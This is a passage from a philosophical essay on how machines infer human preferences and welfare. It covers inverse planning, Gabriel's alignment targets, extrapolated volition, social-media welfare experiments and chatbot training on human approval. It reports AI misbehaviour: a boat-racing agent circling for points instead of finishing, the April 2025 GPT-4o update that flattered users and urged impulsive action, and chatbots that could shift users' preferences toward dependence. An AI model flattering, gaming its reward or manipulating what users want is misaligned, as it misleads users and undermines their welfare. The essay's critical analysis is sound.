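A mistaken assumption about people can distort the goals that a machine infers from their behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by an agent that couldn't attend to everything on the road, then tried to explain its driving with a standard model, which assumes full attention. Even with the best combination of rewards, randomness and discounting, the model couldn't capture how the agent drove.

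The researchers picked this scenario to show that such failures are possible, so it is little evidence of how common they are. The failure was also easy to detect because the model fitted badly. A wrong model that fits well, as with the woman who picks cake 73% of the time, is more dangerous because the observer can't detect the error from the data.

Sometimes a choice looks like a mistake because the observer's records are incomplete. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that a doctor may know things about a patient that never reach the database. Suppose she withholds a drug because the patient looks frail, but the database contains only his test results. An observer relying on the database may think she made a mistake or cares too little about treating him.

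Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change to the recorded information that would make the expert's decisions look optimal. This check is useful because a small change suggests that a missing fact could easily explain the decisions. But it doesn't show that the fact was really missing, and a large enough change might make almost any decision look optimal.

People also learn from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring the preferences of uncertain or error-prone people assumed that the way they choose stays fixed. Someone who has just moved to a town may try six restaurants before settling on one. Her first five visits show that she was looking for a good restaurant, not that she liked the ones she tried. Likewise, if the orphan monk ever leaves the monastery, his first few jobs may reveal more about his ignorance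 than about what suits him.

### What should a machine do with a preference it has inferred?

An observer who has solved all these problems and knows exactly what a person is trying to achieve still doesn't know whether achieving it would be good for the person. A correct reward function would give Gosling's visit to his depressed acquaintance a higher number than the walk he gave up, whether he longed to help or went out of duty. The numbers reflect everything that moves a person to act, including motives that go against her own interests, as a whistleblower's may.

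Designers therefore have to decide what a machine should follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets and stresses that they differ significantly. Suppose Ana tells an AI assistant to accept the promotion without noticing that the contract states the wrong salary.

| Target | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Accept the contract as it stands |
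| Her intentions | Get the salary corrected, then accept |
| Her revealed preferences | Accept, because she has taken every promotion so far |
| Her ideal preferences | Decline, because she would if she knew what the job was like |
| Her interests | Decline if pleasant days matter most, accept if her satisfaction with her life does |
| Values | Also consider the twelve people she would manage |

Gabriel warns against following instructions too literally. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. An AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. These cases are good reasons to follow a person's intentions rather than her instructions, but she can also intend something that is bad for her.

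Gabriel argues that designers still face moral questions when a machine infers goals from behaviour. They have to decide whose behaviour the machine should learn from, and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel or unreasonable. A welfarist faces the same difficulty with the onlookers at a beating. Gabriel adds that people's choices and moral beliefs can be mistaken, so a machine can't work out what it ought to do just by studying them.

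Gabriel also points out that the technical method may favour some moral theories over others. A system that maximises reward resembles a utilitarian who maximises happiness, and it may be harder to make such a system respect rights that no amount of benefit can outweigh. Being easy to program doesn't make a theory more likely to be true, though a welfarist might welcome the advantage. Gabriel wants designers to look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, which goes well beyond measuring anyone's welfare.

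### Extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a target close to ideal preferences. An early AI would work out what humanity would want if it were better informed, and use the answer to decide what kind of far more powerful AI to create.

The proposal is meant to be something a machine could carry out, at least approximately. Telling a chess program to make good moves is useless unless the programmer can say what makes a move good. Once she has defined a winning position, the program can search for moves that lead to one, even if it can't search every possibility. "What is good for Ana" needs a definition just as "a good move" does, and "what Ana would want if she knew more" sounds closer to an instruction that a program could follow.

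For one person, the machine would first build a model that predicts her decisions. It would then separate what she ultimately wants from what she believes, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. In the original model, Loeb's thirsty man drinks the poison, but he leaves the glass alone once the machine corrects his false belief.

The difficult step is separating what the man wants from what he believes. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that even a perfect model of his behaviour doesn't determine which parts of it are goals and which are errors. The poison is an easy case because we already assume that he doesn't want to poison himself. The machine would need many such assumptions, and in harder cases people would disagree about them. If Infante and colleagues are right that there is often no inner rational agent, some of his choices may not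 come from any stable goal.

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson asked whether Sobel's objections to fully informed advisors also apply to Yudkowsky's plan. They think the plan can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because it is only a way of finding out what is good for someone.

They then test Sobel's objections against the parliament of informed selves:

- Voting and trading settle disagreements between different versions of Ana.
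- Each member lives only one life, so Sobel's worries about memory and madness don't arise in the same way.
- Members used to much better lives might still want the real Ana dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson don't claim to have solved this.

The parliament also has its own problems. No member can compare all the lives if some can be judged only from the inside. If most possible lives would drive Ana mad, most members of a parliament chosen at random would be mad. A welfarist would also have to ask whether simulations detailed enough to represent Ana would have well-being themselves.

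Voting may also be the wrong way to combine their views. Equal votes don't measure how much each person gains or loses, and it isn't clear why they would measure this any better among versions of one person. Muehlhauser and Williamson could answer that the result only needs to be good enough, but checking that would require other evidence about what is good for Ana.

Yudkowsky answers the worry about advisors who would rather Ana were dead. People tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, so an advisor who had known a wonderful life might see Ana's life as a terrible loss. Yudkowsky would have the machine judge outcomes directly and keep an accurate model of how they would feel to the real Ana, who would experience a modest improvement as a gain. This seems a good answer if the machine can remove the effect of loss without changing what Ana cares about. But to do that, the machine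 must again distinguish her errors from her goals.

He also denies that a machine should give weight to every desire a person might come to have. If he became addicted to heroin he would want it desperately, but he doesn't think that is a reason to give it to him now. He wants the machine to judge such future desires by his present values. This works well for Parfit's addict, who would reject the drug beforehand. But if the machine used the orphan monk's present values in the same way, it might leave him in the monastery, even though he would love gardening if he tried it. Before the machine extrapolated anything, its designers would have to tell it how to distinguish new desires that are like an addiction from those that are like the monk's love of gardening.

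## What happens when systems are built to give people what they choose or approve?

Companies already use people's behaviour and approval to shape social media feeds and chatbots, though by much cruder methods than Yudkowsky proposed. A feed typically ranks posts by how likely someone is to watch, share or reply to them, and developers train chatbots partly on which answers people say they like. Companies can then try to increase engagement or approval, but a rise in either doesn't always mean that people are better off.

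### A month without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) report a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being.

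Facebook users usually want a substantial payment to give up the site for a month. An economist who measures welfare by that payment would count the month without Facebook as a loss, while one who relies on reported well-being would count it as a gain.

After the experiment, participants used Facebook less and put a lower value on it. Allcott and colleagues think the usual economic measures may therefore overstate how much Facebook benefits its users. An informed-desire theorist can agree, since the participants now knew what a month without it was like. But the participants may just have lost the habit. Someone who stops phoning her sister for a month might also come to value the calls less, and that wouldn't show that the calls were bad for her. The rise in reported well-being makes it more likely that participants learned something, though both explanations can be partly true.

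### Wanting everyone to stop

People's choice to use a product can also mislead an economist when they know exactly what they are choosing. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Each student named the smallest payment she would accept. The researchers later drew an offer of real money at random, which she could take only if it was at least that much, so asking for more than she really wanted would only risk losing an offer she would have liked.

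The researchers asked about three situations. These are the average answers from people who used the platform.

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have offered to pay the other participants at her university to deactivate | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at her university, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

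So the average user wanted money to leave alone but would have given up money for everyone to leave together. Let u(1, X) be a student's utility from using the platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) her utility from staying off it. If we set her utility when nobody uses it at zero, then

value of her own access = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value to her of the platform's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = u(1, X)

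Taken at face value, these figures mean that the average TikTok user is $24 worse off than she would be if TikTok didn't exist. She is still right to use it, because staying away while everyone else used it would leave her $79 worse off (u(0, X) = −$79), which is $55 more than she loses by using it.

A company could raise the first figure without improving its product. If it made non-users feel more left out, so that u(0, X) fell to −$100, the average user would demand $76 to leave, even though she enjoyed TikTok no more than before. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some companies may already benefit from a similar effect. For example, iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which may increase iPhone sales by making it embarrassing not to have one.

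A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues 2026), reports that 83% of participants who didn't use TikTok, and 56% of those who didn't use Instagram, would also pay something for a collective break. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5% of the students said they would prefer a world without map apps, so they weren't just hostile to phones.

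The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. Only 57% of the people who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students probably feel more social pressure than older people. The results also varied with the question asked. While 60% of TikTok users would pay for a collective break, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. On Instagram, 46% would pay and 57% would prefer a world without it. Some difference isn't surprising, because a month off with one's classmates isn't the same as a world where the app never existed.

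A preference theorist can accept all of this. The $55 and the $24 both measure preferences, but about different options. No student can choose by herself whether TikTok exists, so her use of it doesn't show that she is glad it exists. To find that out, an official has to ask people about options that none of them has individually.

### Engagement and what people say they want

A feed's designers could also ask people which posts they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two approaches on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether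 they wanted to see tweets like it.

The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after reading them, by 0.27, but also slightly happier, by 0.12. Overall, they wanted to see the selected tweets a little more than the most recent ones (0.06), but they wanted to see the selected political tweets less (−0.18).

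Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with this ranking. So for political tweets, what kept people on the site differed from what they said they wanted. Otherwise, Milli and colleagues' results are more favorable to the ranking than critics of social media might expect. A hedonist couldn't easily say whether the ranking was good for readers, because it increased both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and the study didn't measure how long those feelings lasted or how their intensity compared.

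Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what she said she wanted. The new top ten tweets were less angry and less partisan, and made readers happier. But the tweets were less partisan mostly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

This is a problem for a welfarist, who has to count the targets of the hostility as well as the reader. The reader's answers reflect only what she wants to see. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, much of the problem went away, but this added a goal that readers hadn't asked for. A welfarist can defend the addition by its effects on other people. The experiment also can't show how such a ranking would work on a whole platform, because it had only twenty tweets to choose from,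 half of them already selected for engagement. People might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if more such tweets were available.

One reason for the gap may be that people often reply to posts because they dislike them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They compared each person's ranking of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed in the posts that person might see. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −1 that they were reversed.

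People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts. So people had chosen accounts that roughly matched their values, and the ranking then favoured posts that matched them less well. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

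The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well. Replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If someone replies to a post to call it disgraceful, the ranking treats her reply as a reason to show her more similar posts. Epstein and colleagues think this could create a feedback loop, but they haven't tested it, and their evidence on what individuals did comes from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Even so, ranking posts this way is a simple example of the problem of inferring goals from behaviour.

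### Training chatbots on approval

Chatbot developers ask for approval more directly. They start with a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Part of the score is often based on human judgments. Usually, raters compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward function to their choices with the same formula used for cake and salad. The reward function can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

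A rater can prefer an answer because it is correct or because it flatters her, and her recorded choice doesn't show which. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after an answer. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

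As a simplified example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 5, while users rate them 5 and 9.

| Weight on main signal and on users | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 50% and 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Engineers can unintentionally cause a model to flatter people by giving users' approval more weight, which sounds like a way to serve them better.

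OpenAI's tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. They covered the model's skills, behaviour and safety, but none was designed to detect flattery. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI's explanation of the problem is plausible, but it is the company's own early assessment, and several things changed at once, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

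A thumbs-up is poor evidence of welfare on any of the theories considered so far, because it records approval of one answer at one moment. If a chatbot tells Ana that she is certain to thrive in the new job, she may enjoy the answer and give it a thumbs-up, even though it makes her less likely to find out what the job is like.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

Flattery may wear off if people have time to tire of it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar behaviour, relationship-seeking, with 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied the model's relationship-seeking behaviour by adding a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity while it wrote. Adding the vector made the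 model warm and personal, with jokes and claims about its own feelings, and subtracting the vector made it cold and formal. They randomly assigned participants to one of five strengths, and to conversations about either their own feelings or British politics.

After the first conversation, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired slightly of the warm models and came to like the cold ones more. People never rated the warm models as more helpful.

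Ratings of single conversations overestimate how much people will like a warm model later, which is a problem for developers who train models on those ratings. But if people only grew bored with the model, they could stop using it.

Some measures of attachment moved the other way. Sadness at the end of conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, was 6 points higher with the warm models and rose over the month. People who had used these models were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the warm models had made no detectable difference to that interest a month later. Meanwhile, people in the main experiment felt less and less understood by the AI.

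Kirk and colleagues treated separation distress as a sign of wanting, and ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was as a measure of liking. They then sorted people by how their wanting and liking had changed.

| Liking over the month | Wanting over the month | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Did not rise | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

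The people in the bottom row wanted the AI more while liking it less, which is how psychologists describe some addictions. The figure for that row includes people who talked to the cold models, and because the four groups cover everyone, some people in each may have barely changed. The random assignment gives better evidence of what warmth did. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more ended up in the bottom row. For every 11 people who talked about their feelings with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one, about one more did.

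Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the AI, and someone can be sad that something is ending without wanting much more of it. However, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and they had reported much more separation distress than the others.

People's mood was about 2.5 points better after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on anxiety, depression, loneliness or general well-being. People who talked about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But their emotional health was no different from that of people who had only one conversation, so this isn't good evidence that talking to an AI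 about feelings is harmful. Surprisingly, discussing politics seems to have done people some good, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation groups.

A developer who measured welfare by demand would count the warm models as a success. A hedonist would see a small, disappearing benefit. A desire theorist would need to know whether people in the bottom row found the AI appealing or only felt driven to return to it. Heathwood draws this distinction between genuine attraction and a disposition to act.

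### Changing the preferences that count

If a product can change what people want, its developers can raise the product's score without satisfying the preferences people started with. Suppose Bob can spend each evening with friends or talking to a chatbot. A month of warm conversation with the chatbot would change how strongly he wants each.

| | Strength of desire at first | Strength after a month |
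|---|---|---|
| Evening with friends | 6 | 3 |
| Evening with the chatbot | 2 | 7 |

Engineers score the chatbot by the strength of the desire that Bob satisfies each evening. If the chatbot encourages him to see his friends, it scores 6 every evening. If it keeps him talking, it scores 2 an evening at first and 7 once his desires have changed. If they change all at once after 30 evenings, the second approach is by then behind by 4 × 30 = 120. It gains 1 every evening after that, so it draws level after 150 evenings in total and has the higher total over a year.

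The chatbot can manipulate Bob without planning to. Training makes whatever behaviour scored well more likely, and over a long enough period, the behaviour that changed his preferences scores better. Scoring the chatbot over a longer period is a good remedy for flattery that people soon tire of, but it makes matters worse here, because a system scored over one month would send Bob to his friends.

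An evening with friends is better for Bob by 4 according to his original desires, while an evening with the chatbot is better by 4 according to his later ones. If engineers count only the original desires, they protect Bob, but the same rule would keep the orphan monk in the monastery, as it would with Yudkowsky's machine. If they count the later desires, they would have to treat any successful manipulation as justified. They could count only changes that the person would have approved beforehand. This would rule out most addictions, but also the monk's love of gardening, because he can't approve of a love he can't yet imagine.

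A hedonist avoids this puzzle, because she only has to ask which evenings are more pleasant. The people in Kirk and colleagues' experiment who wanted the AI more and liked it less give her a clear reason to object. But if the chatbot had taught Bob to enjoy its company more than he had ever enjoyed his friends', she would have to approve, as long as his friends didn't suffer too much.

Kirk and colleagues show that a month of conversation can change what people want. They don't show that training teaches models to exploit this, because the researchers set how warm each model would be and nobody rewarded the models for making people attached. There is some reason to think that ordinary training also makes models warmer. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to rate how much 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 tried to form relationships, and the ratings rose by about one point a year on a ten-point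 scale. The typical 2025 model was slightly less warm than the model people in the experiment became most attached to.

Such changes also make it harder to find out what people wanted in the first place. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow, but they point out that people often follow accounts because the ranking has shown them those accounts. The longer someone uses a feed, the less a researcher can learn from her choices about what she would have wanted without it.

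### Satisfaction and pleasantness as targets

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on getting AI to follow human values. They found that most don't define "values" and rely heavily on preferences instead. They worry that relying on preferences reduces complicated ideas to a choice between two answers. They also note that researchers increasingly use AI models instead of people to judge the answers, which may leave people fewer ways to object.

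OpenAI's first response to the flattery problem was to plan to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The new approach comes closest to a life satisfaction theory, but a person can be satisfied with ChatGPT without being satisfied with her life. She could be very pleased with a chatbot that had slowly replaced her friends. Her later judgement would also depend on memory and on preferences that the chatbot may have helped to form.

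OpenAI also said that it would hold back a model if testers had serious concerns about its behaviour, even if users liked it. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages flattery. This rule governs conduct and doesn't measure welfare, but an informed-desire theorist can defend it because flattery gives people false beliefs about themselves and their plans. The defence is weaker for someone who knows that the chatbot is flattering her and enjoys it without being misled. Refusing to flatter her would need another justification, such as the risk that she will come to depend on it.

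A hedonist would predict how people will feel. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained models on people's rankings of more than 26,000 short videos to predict how pleasant a video is to watch. They offer these predictions as a better guide to well-being than watch time, since videos that make people envious or angry can hold their attention.

Mazeika and colleagues at least state the theory their method depends on. But they measure only pleasantness while watching, and a hedonist also has to count what happens afterwards. A documentary about lung cancer may be unpleasant for an hour but give a smoker ten more years of pleasant life. Feeds that maximised pleasantness would also be less likely to show people bad news they need. Mazeika and colleagues discourage using the data in real products because their raters may not represent other cultures or individuals.

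### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop treating preferences as the target. On their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, which can conflict in ways no single number can represent. Preferences also change over time and with the situation. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards for that task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate these standards.

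We already judge many people this way. A good accountant warns a client about a tax bill even if he would rather not hear about it, and she doesn't try to make him more dependent on her. If the chatbot had to meet a similar standard, it would not encourage Bob to give up his friends, and its designers wouldn't have to decide whether his earlier or later desires had more authority. His friends might also have a say in what the standard should be.

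The proposal doesn't commit its supporters to any theory of welfare, which is often an advantage. People who disagree about whether well-being is pleasure or the satisfaction of desires can still agree that a medical chatbot shouldn't invent test results. But the proposal isn't welfarist, because its standards get their authority from people's agreement. Someone who judges policies only by well-being could adopt the standards as Harsanyi adopts rules, on the grounds that people are better off when systems follow them. She would need a measure of well-being to check whether this is true, and to choose between standards when the negotiators disagree.

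Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that negotiation places the burden of working out and explaining their values on the people affected. Groups with the time and organisations to take part will probably do better than others, so the process could increase existing inequalities. Stakeholders may also have different standards for the same role. In a hospital, for example, nurses may emphasise speaking up for the patient, while doctors concentrate on getting the diagnosis right. A standard that averaged their views could suit neither group.

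Another approach still focuses on the individual but records more than her choices. Li describes a 2025 proposal by Edelman and colleagues for "thick" models of value, which include the reasons for a value and evidence that it deserves to be a norm. A thin model might record that Bob chose the chatbot on seven evenings out of ten, while a thick one might record that he values friends who know him well enough to tell him when he is wrong. A chatbot that always agrees with him doesn't give him that, however often he returns to it. Edelman and colleagues hope that requiring a justification will keep out values that come from manipulation or addiction.

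How far a welfarist without objective goods can accept this model depends on its justification. If Bob's reasons come from his own attitudes, and the evidence is about what he would still value after learning how the chatbot affects him, then the model is a more detailed version of an informed-desire theory. It also takes much more work to apply than counting clicks, since someone has to ask Bob about his reasons and check that the chatbot hasn't supplied them. But if Bob understands all of this and still prefers the chatbot's company for its own sake, a designer who overrules him because friendship with people is worth more is treating friendship as an objective good.
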